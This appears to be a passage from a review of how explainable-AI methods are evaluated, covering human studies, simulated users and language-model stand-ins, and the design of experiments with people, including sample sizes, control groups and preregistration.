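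The explanation was a heat map over the curve. In the fully correct version, it covered the 30 points that mattered. In the others, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85, 70 or 55 per cent of the highlighted area was in the right place. The map did not show whether the highlighted stretch held a peak or a valley, so people could not read the AI's output from it. Each of the 200 participants saw one version of the map, practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's output for 20 more. Afterwards, they described the pattern they thought the AI was using.

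| Map in the right place | Average accuracy | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

As expected, predictions were better on average at each higher level of map correctness. They dropped significantly when correctness fell from 100 to 70 per cent (by 14.6 points) and from 85 to 70 per cent (by 8.1 points). The difference between 100 and 85 per cent was inconclusive, with a 95 per cent interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. The researchers found no significant drop between 70 and 55 per cent and could rule out a drop of ten points or more.

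They interpret this as a threshold somewhere between 100 and 70 per cent, below which further errors in the explanation do little extra harm. A simpler reading is that performance declined steadily until it approached chance. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and people who saw the 70 per cent maps scored little better than that. The estimated losses from 100 to 85 and from 85 to 70 are similar, and a steady decline that stops at chance would look much the same as a threshold. On an easier task, the step from 70 to 55 might matter. The experiment also had no group without maps, so it can't show whether the worst maps were merely uninformative or misdirected people's attention.

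This result is compatible with Colin and colleagues' result. Correctness helps when nothing else varies and the experimenters know exactly how correct each explanation is. When a designer compares real methods, the maps also differ in other ways, and a formula such as deletion only estimates their correctness. A slightly higher faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence that people will learn more from a method's maps.

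Even a perfect score would not guarantee understanding. Only 23 of the 51 people with fully correct maps predicted at least 80 per cent of the outputs, and 11 of those 23 could not name the right pattern. Some participants described only the highlighted areas, not the curve underneath.

People's own ratings were no better as a substitute for measuring their accuracy. The ratings used five items adapted from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. When the maps were fully correct, ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.28 to 0.43, but for the other maps most of the correlations were close to zero. A designer who doesn't know whether an explanation is correct therefore can't use ratings to tell reliably whether people have learned from it.

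### Simulated users trained for the task

Formulas for faithfulness don't account for the reader, so some researchers train a second model as a stand-in for the reader and measure whether explanations help it. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) calls the model being explained the teacher and the simulated user the student. The student learns to predict the teacher's outputs from examples, with or without explanations, and is then tested on new inputs without explanations. The score is how much the explanations improve the student's accuracy.

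Withholding explanations during the test prevents label leakage, and a student can train on thousands of examples, whereas Hase and Bansal's participants studied 16. But the researchers have to decide how the student will use an explanation. Pruthi and colleagues tried two methods on text. In one, they penalised the student for attending to words that weren't highlighted. In the other, they trained it to predict the highlights as well as the output.

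How the student uses an explanation can matter more than the explanation itself. The researchers first tried their method on film reviews in which people had highlighted the passages that supported the label. After training on 600 reviews, the student was right 75.5 per cent of the time without the highlights, 81.5 per cent with the attention penalty and 75.2 per cent when it had to predict the highlights. With 1,200 reviews, the attention penalty raised accuracy by 2.9 points and predicting the highlights raised it by 1.4.

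Pruthi and colleagues compared seven attribution methods for text classifiers. Explanations based on attention and integrated gradients helped student models most, and LIME and plain gradients helped least. The rankings were moderately to highly similar across different student models and ways of learning, which suggests that the method is stable. Results with people might still differ. According to an appendix to *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), the results of Pruthi and colleagues' own study with human participants differed significantly from the automated ones.

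In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues design their simulated user to follow a human experiment more closely. They train a model, which they call an agent, on the information participants would see and the correct answers to the questions they would be asked. They train a separate agent for each kind of explanation and test it on new questions. If an agent trained with LIME explanations does much better than one trained with SHAP explanations, LIME contains more of the information needed for that task.

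They compared agents with people on three tasks, all using tables of data. For forward simulation, they took the human results from Hase and Bansal. For the other two tasks, they recruited 80 Mechanical Turk workers each, 20 for each kind of explanation. In the counterfactual task, people decided whether a model's output would rise if a feature increased. In the debugging task, they decided whether the training data had a particular fault, which was that missing ages had been replaced with the average age. One of the explanations came from a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature.

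| Task | Explanation | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 94.2% | 81.9% |
| | Anchor | 89.2% | 75.8% |
| | None | 82.3% | 70.7% |
| Counterfactual | LIME | 94.5% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 52.5% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 53.5% | 45.7% |
| | None | 55.6% | 48.6% |
| Debugging | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | Model's outputs only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

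The agents in the first two tasks had trained on 16 examples. For each question in the debugging task, agents and people saw information about 1,000 data points, which people viewed as scatter plots.

Wherever there was a large gap between agents, there was one between people too. LIME was best for the counterfactual task but did poorly at debugging, so the agents revealed differences that a single ranking of methods would not show. The counterfactual result is consistent with how the methods work. LIME fits a straight line to the model's behaviour near the input, so the sign of a feature's weight suggests whether the output will rise or fall if the feature increases. A positive SHAP score means that the feature's present value raised the output, but it gives little information about the effect of a higher value.

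LIME came first for both the agent and the people in forward simulation, but this match is weaker evidence than it looks because their tasks were rather different. The agent saw an explanation of each test item, and LIME's weights can reveal the output. Hase and Bansal's participants saw no explanations during their forward test. The human figures in the table also correspond to Hase and Bansal's averages for tabular data, which combine forward and counterfactual tests.

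Smaller gaps between agents do not reliably predict results with people. On the counterfactual task, agents trained on 1,000 examples did slightly better with SHAP than with GAM, and worst with no explanation. People did best with no explanation, then GAM, then SHAP, though none of these differences was significant. Chen, Johnson and colleagues advise researchers to rely only on significant differences between agents, and to use those to decide what to test on people.

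For that purpose, an agent's failure is more informative than its success. If an agent with plenty of examples can't answer from the explanation, the explanation probably lacks the necessary information, though people may be able to supply it from their own knowledge. An agent's success shows only that the information is present. With 1,000 examples and LIME, the counterfactual agent was right 99.7 per cent of the time, but people averaged 69.4 per cent because many but not all of them learned to use the weights.

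### Language models that bypass the explanation

A language model can read an explanation in a prompt, as a person reads one on a screen, without special training. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used language models in this way to compare methods that explain a text classifier through the concepts it has learned. For example, a classifier that recognises people's professions may have a concept for dentists, which the explanation presents through words such as "dentistry" and "teeth".

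The fullest version of the test gives the language model the names of the categories, the concepts that matter for each, and 20 texts with the classifier's outputs and the concepts behind them. The language model then predicts the classifier's outputs for 20 new texts. The classifier is wrong on half of the 40 texts. *ConSim* ranked concept methods similarly across datasets, classifiers and language models, and in September 2026 Poché and colleagues found broadly the same order with other classifiers and another language model. A substitute for people needs this consistency, but several language models may agree because they all ignore the explanation.

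The language model is supposed to learn from the explanations how the classifier behaves, and apply this to new texts. Poché and colleagues argue that when it is given category names such as "positive" and "negative", it largely classifies the texts itself instead, which is easier. Its predictions then depend mainly on what it had already learned about film reviews or professions, and the explanations change few of them.

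They tested four language models with up to 15 billion parameters on six sets of texts. Several results point to the shortcut:

- **Removing the information.** Language models scored well from the task and the category names alone, as described under simulatability.
- **Comparing single predictions.** Averaged over models and texts, any two versions of the prompt led to the same prediction 77 to 90 per cent of the time, even when one of them had no examples or explanations.
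- **Comparing predictions with the true labels.** On one set of film reviews, every model given only the category names matched the true label more than 90 per cent of the time. Whatever the prompt contained, the models matched the classifier only 45 to 53 per cent of the time, about as often as a coin toss.
- **Comparing good and bad descriptions.** One method described dentists with words about teeth and dentistry. Another listed only words such as "scholarship" and "professor", as evidence against the category. Both methods had an average score of 71.2 per cent on the set of dentists, physicians and surgeons.
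- **Changing the instructions.** Telling the language model to reproduce the classifier's output, even when it disagreed, generally lowered its score.

Three of the four language models typically scored only one to three points higher with concept explanations than with none. Feature attributions significantly helped one of these three, and written justifications did not reliably help any of them. The fourth model, Llama 3.1, generally did worse with explanations. The scores were also barely usable for ranking methods. Among ten attribution methods, LIME came first by less than half a point, and none of the 45 pairwise differences was significant.

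The researchers call the shortcut a hypothesis, because small gains could also mean that the explanations contained little useful information. The film reviews are the strongest evidence for it, since the models were clearly labelling the reviews themselves. To test it on other tasks, an experimenter could build a classifier that follows a known, unusual rule and state that rule in the explanation. If the language model's predictions still didn't change, a lack of useful information in the explanation could not be the reason.

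*ConSim* also includes a version meant to block this shortcut by hiding the category names behind labels such as "Class_0". In this version, the dummy explanation described earlier, which only reveals the real names, scored 13.8 points above no explanation and 2.2 points above the best real method. With the names visible, it made almost no difference (0.2 points). Removing category names from the explanations would not solve the problem, because a word like "teeth" identifies the dentists nearly as well.

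Poché and colleagues recommend using the dummy as a baseline, choosing unfamiliar or difficult tasks, and including more of the classifier's errors, where knowing the task helps less. They also advise researchers to use several language models, preferably strong ones, and to report each model's results separately. Researchers should repeat the test often enough to get stable averages, and report the size of each effect as well as its statistical significance.

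These changes would make the shortcut less effective or easier to notice. Researchers would still need human results on the same material to learn whether the improved score ranks explanations as people do. Poché and colleagues did not test larger language models or models that reason before answering, so the findings may not apply to them.

In other experiments, language models clearly responded to explanations, but they were not good stand-ins for people, who gained far less from GPT-4's self-explanations. The choice of language model also matters. In Hong and Roth's comparison of explanations for Llama, quoting the most influential sentence helped one language model much more than another, so a designer could not tell from these results whether the sentence is worth showing to people.

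### Descriptions of single units

Some researchers explain a network one unit at a time. A unit is a small component, such as a neuron, that responds more strongly to some inputs than to others. Researchers may describe it with a set of images that activate it or a phrase such as "dogs' ears", and they again have to test whether the description helps anyone predict what the unit will do.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this with people in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2021). Participants looked at images that strongly activated a unit and chose which of two new images would also do so. They were right 92 per cent of the time after seeing photographs, and 82 per cent after seeing synthetic images generated to activate the unit. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*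 (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel collected more than 130,000 human responses to tests of this kind on nine networks. They found none whose units were easier to understand than those of GoogLeNet, a network from 2014.

Researchers could use those responses to check a substitute for participants. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the participant with an automated measure based on how similar images look. Its scores correlated well with the human results and held up in a new experiment with people. The researchers then applied it to more than 70 million units. The evidence for this measure is stronger than for any of the simulated readers above, probably because participants have a narrow task, choosing between two images by their resemblance to a few examples, which a similarity measure can imitate.

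Descriptions in words are harder to check. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 write a description of each neuron in GPT-2, a much smaller model. GPT-4 then used the description to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each piece of a text. A description scores well if the predicted responses rise and fall with the real ones. GPT-4 can't easily bypass the description, because it has no prior knowledge of what a particular neuron does.

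People who compared descriptions tended to prefer the ones with higher scores. But preference is weaker evidence than performance, and a description with serious errors may still score well. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, found that many common scores for such descriptions stayed the same after massive changes to the labels marking where a concept occurs. A researcher using such a score could not tell whether a neuron described as responding to dogs responds to all dogs or only to poodles. If it responds only to poodles, someone who relied on the description would make wrong predictions about every other breed.

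## Designing a study that can answer the question

Researchers who propose an explanation method seldom test it on people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched titles and abstracts in Scopus, a large database of publications. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 253 also contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". They checked those 253 by hand and found that 128, or 0.7 per cent of the total, reported a study with people.

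The true share is probably higher, because the search required "human" or "user" just before a word such as "test", "trial" or "interview". The list did not include "study", so the search would have missed an abstract that mentions only a "user study". Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would bring the share to only 7 per cent. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* covers a narrower set, 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve leading conferences between 2014 and 2020. It found user studies in 22 per cent of them, and the share stayed at around a fifth over those years. Only 23 per cent of those studies involved experts in the subject, which is about one in twenty of the 312 papers.

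Many user studies are small or poorly described. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reviews 121 of them, which had between 3 and 680 participants, with an average of 95. Only 34 reported anything about what participants knew about AI. Suh and colleagues found 13 papers that did not give the number of participants, and many whose only question was something like whether people thought the method was explainable. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, examined 274 healthcare papers in detail. They rejected 39 because nobody had evaluated the explanation itself, and 18 because the participants lacked the relevant knowledge, such as laypeople judging breast cancer predictions.

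### The task and the control groups

Suppose researchers want to know whether highlighting words helps people predict the outputs of a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Participants study 20 reviews with the classifier's outputs, then predict its outputs for 20 new reviews. Only the first 20 have highlights, so the highlights can't reveal the outputs participants have to predict, a problem called label leakage.

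A study can easily give away the answers it asks participants to predict. Stumpf, Teso and Daly propose a sample design in *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany. In this design, nurses predict how urgently an AI ranks patients while they look at its explanation for the same patients. One of the explanations shows what would have to change for the AI to rank patient B above patient A, so nurses who read it already know that the AI ranked A first.

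The film study needs several control groups, because each comparison answers a different question:

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Real highlights and none | The whole effect of adding highlights |
| Real highlights and random ones | The effect of which words the method picks |
| Random highlights and none | The effect of having any highlights, good or bad |
| Real highlights and a person's | How far the method falls short of a good explanation |

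A study with a random control also needs a group that sees no highlights, because random highlights can mislead people. If people score 62 per cent with no highlights, 55 with random ones and 63 with real ones, the method beats the random control by eight points but improves on no highlights by only one. The person who writes the human version has to study the classifier's outputs first, and not just mark what makes a review negative. If even that version doesn't help, the task may be too hard to show a difference between methods. All groups should see the same reviews with the same outputs, as in the experiments on apartment prices.

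### When chance is not 50 per cent

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, used random explanations as a control, though their task was not forward simulation. They showed 796 Mechanical Turk workers ten pairs of models that estimate the price of Airbnb listings, and asked which model in each pair would be more accurate on new listings. For each model, workers saw its error on one listing and a bar chart of the features that mattered most. The charts came from SHAP, two kinds of linear regression (ridge and lasso), or random numbers. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

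| Bar chart | 19 features | Eight more features |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.5 | 60.2 |
| Ridge | 55.1 | 46.7 |
| Lasso | 54.1 | 54.3 |
| SHAP | 52.6 | 69.5 |

With the longer list of features, workers who saw random charts, which contained no information, were right 60.2 per cent of the time. Dinu and colleagues suspect that these workers simply chose the model with the smaller error on the listing in front of them, which was the right choice in six of the ten pairs with the longer list and five of the ten with the shorter one. SHAP seems to add 19.5 points when compared with a coin toss, but it adds only 9.3 over the random charts.

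Even the 9.3 points may not be due to SHAP's charts. The two models behind those charts differed much more in accuracy (0.65 against 0.29) than the two behind the ridge charts (0.61 against 0.46), so the better one may have been easier to spot. Dinu and colleagues also had no group without charts, so they can't tell whether the random charts did any harm.

To separate the skill of a participant from the difficulty of a question, Dinu and colleagues used an item-response model, a tool from psychological testing. In simplified form:

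probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β + θ))

Here α is the participant's ability, β is how easy the item is, and θ is the effect of the explanation. For an average participant (α = 0) and an item of easiness 0.49, an explanation with θ = 0.41 raises the chance of a right answer from 62 to 71 per cent. On a very easy item (β = 2.5), the same explanation raises it only from 92 to 95 per cent. In the Airbnb data, items varied in easiness much more than workers varied in ability, so the chance of a right answer depended more on the pair of models than on the worker.

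### How many people

Hase and Bansal's participants predicted about 62 per cent of a film-review classifier's outputs before they saw any explanations. Suppose the researchers want to be able to detect a rise from 62 to 71 per cent. They accept a 5 per cent risk of a false positive and want 80 per cent power, which means an 80 per cent chance of a significant result if the rise is real. If each person answers one question, each group needs

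n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.62 × 0.38 + 0.71 × 0.29) / 0.09² ≈ 430 people

The first bracket sets the false-positive risk and the power, the second is the variation in right and wrong answers, and 0.09 is the difference the study should detect.

Having each person answer 20 questions does not reduce this to 430/20, or about 22 people, because answers from the same person tend to be alike. Someone who has misunderstood the classifier will get many items wrong. If two answers from one person have a correlation of 0.1, each group needs

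430 × (1 + 19 × 0.1) / 20 ≈ 62 people

Adding more questions soon stops helping much. With 40 questions, each group still needs 53 people, and it can never need fewer than 430 × 0.1 = 43, however many questions are added. Smaller effects require much larger groups. Detecting a rise of 4.5 points would take more than 250 people per group.

Researchers often start from a conventional effect size instead. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) assumed a "medium" effect, which required 53 people in each of six groups. With two groups and the assumptions above, a medium effect would be about nine points of accuracy. Researchers who use this convention don't have to decide how many points would matter, but I would rather they chose that number themselves and justified it.

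### How many items

A sample of 62 people per group is large enough only if the 20 test reviews are the only ones that matter. Highlights may help a lot on some reviews and not at all on others. Suppose they help by nine points on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points between reviews. With only 20 reviews, the average gain has a standard error of 15/√20 = 3.4 points, so even with a million participants, the researchers could estimate the average gain over all reviews only to within about seven points either way. When this variation is included, 62 people per group give them roughly a 50 per cent chance of detecting the nine-point gain, rather than 80 per cent.

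Researchers can leave out the variation between reviews if they claim only that highlights helped on the 20 reviews they tested. To claim more, they could draw 100 reviews at random and give each participant a different 20, which cuts the standard error due to the choice of reviews to 1.5 points. The analysis also has to let the benefit of the explanation differ from item to item. Dinu and colleagues' model lets items differ only in how easy they are. Stumpf and colleagues recommend looking at people's performance on each question rather than at a single total.

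The researchers must also decide how often the classifier should be wrong. In a sample study on correcting a medical classifier, Stumpf and colleagues advise three errors in 20 images, because people quickly lose trust in a system that makes many. But three errors provide little evidence about whether people can predict when the classifier will be wrong. Ten would provide more, but people would then see a much worse classifier than the real one.

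People also improve with practice. If every group takes a test before and after the training, researchers can use the group without highlights to measure how much improvement comes from practice, which Hase and Bansal's design did not allow. Each participant should belong to only one group, because people can't forget highlights they have already seen. Showing the reviews in random order keeps practice from favouring particular ones, and withholding feedback during the test limits further learning.

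### Who takes part

Laypeople are suitable participants if the explanation is meant for them or the claim is about how people read highlights in general. Stumpf and colleagues think online participants could act as job applicants judging a hiring system, but doubt they could stand in for hiring managers. Experts are scarce, and Suh and colleagues found several papers that had tested only two or three. Under the assumptions above, a study cannot make up for so few participants by asking each one more questions.

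Researchers should check that participants understand the task before assigning them to groups. If they exclude people after the training, they may lose more from the group with the most confusing material, and the groups will then no longer be comparable.

Online participants may also get a language model to answer for them. In surveys from July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, suspected under 10 per cent of participants on the recruitment platform Prolific of using one to write an answer, and over 80 per cent on Mechanical Turk, but could not confirm this. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for AI agents that complete whole surveys. Across seven platforms, between 6 per cent (Prolific) and 41 per cent (Mechanical Turk) of respondents failed at least one of five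 tests, compared with 2.4 per cent of people who took the survey in person. The researchers had discarded other tests that more than 16 per cent of the in-person participants failed, as these would have removed many genuine answers.

Language models can bias a simulation study as well as add noise to it, because they may gain more from explanations than people do. If people gain 2 points and language models gain 15, the average gain in a study where models give a fifth of the answers will be 4.6 points.

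Language models pass ordinary attention checks. Xu and Malkin found records of typing and pasting more useful, but these don't help when participants only click "positive" or "negative". Asking participants to type their reasons for a few predictions would provide such a record and also show what they think the classifier is doing. Blocking copy and paste lowered the quality of answers on Mechanical Turk. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, consider supervised video sessions the most secure option, but these take far more staff time and raise privacy concerns.

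### Fixing the analysis in advance

A study of explanations can easily measure accuracy, speed, confidence, trust and satisfaction. If the explanation affects none of them and the five results are independent, testing each at the 5 per cent level gives a 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent, chance of at least one false positive. Researchers could also try many other measures. At the Dagstuhl seminar, Timo Speith reported finding nearly 250 properties proposed for evaluating explainable AI in 160 publications.

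Preregistration means recording the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting data. For the film study, the researchers would name accuracy on new reviews as the main outcome, say which groups they will compare, and fix the sample size and the rules for excluding people. They can still report satisfaction, but they can't make it the main result if the accuracy results are disappointing. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a guide to reporting AI evaluations, also calls for researchers to report how they handled optional stopping, which means checking the results repeatedly during data collection and stopping once they are significant. This produces more false positives than the 5 per cent the researchers planned for.

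One statistically significant result is weak evidence about the size of an effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that effects in replications in the social and behavioural sciences are typically less than half as large as the originals. A team that wants to replicate a nine-point gain should therefore plan for 4.5 points or fewer, which requires at least four times as many people. Nava Tintarev told the Dagstuhl seminar that replications are rare in explainable AI, and the need for larger samples may be one reason.

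A replication is harder to interpret when it changes the task. Dinu and colleagues recruited similar participants to Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues and also used housing prices, but found no evidence that the number of features mattered. Their participants chose between models instead of predicting a model's output, so this result doesn't contradict the earlier finding that people predict a model's output better when it uses fewer features. Repeating the older experiments exactly is also becoming difficult, because Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

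### From cheap tests to real users

It is better to find out whether an explanation is wrong about the model before running a study with hundreds of people. Stumpf and colleagues would first check its fidelity to the model and its stability, meaning that similar inputs get similar explanations. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) sets out a longer sequence. Researchers first define a real use with people who know the field. They then choose several explanation methods, along with alternatives that are not explanations, and narrow these down with formulas and simulated users. A study with a simplified task can narrow them further before the final test with real users.

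Chen and Talwalkar used part of this sequence to study how conference organisers match papers with reviewers. In a simplified version of the task, most people who saw highlights from popular explanation methods found them helpful, but they made worse decisions than people who saw only the model's score. Highlights that marked similar passages in the two documents, without explaining the model, led to better decisions than either of these displays. If the researchers had compared only explanation methods, they would have missed the most useful display.

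Researchers studying credit card and other online payments tested explanations directly on fraud analysts, because the company Feedzai could supply both the analysts and past transactions with known outcomes. The analysts made no better decisions with explanations from LIME, SHAP or a third method than with the model's score alone. The study was hard to organise because the analysts had to take time away from their regular work. But where such people and data are available, a simplified study with laypeople would be an unnecessary step, since its result would still need testing on the analysts.

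Other claims, such as that an explanation is faithful, don't need a human-grounded study. Suh and colleagues accept that broad testing is probably unnecessary when scientists use an explanation to discover a principle in their own field, because other experts can check the principle directly. An auditor needs to understand the system, but a study of laypeople can't show whether the explanations are faithful and stable and cover enough cases for an audit.
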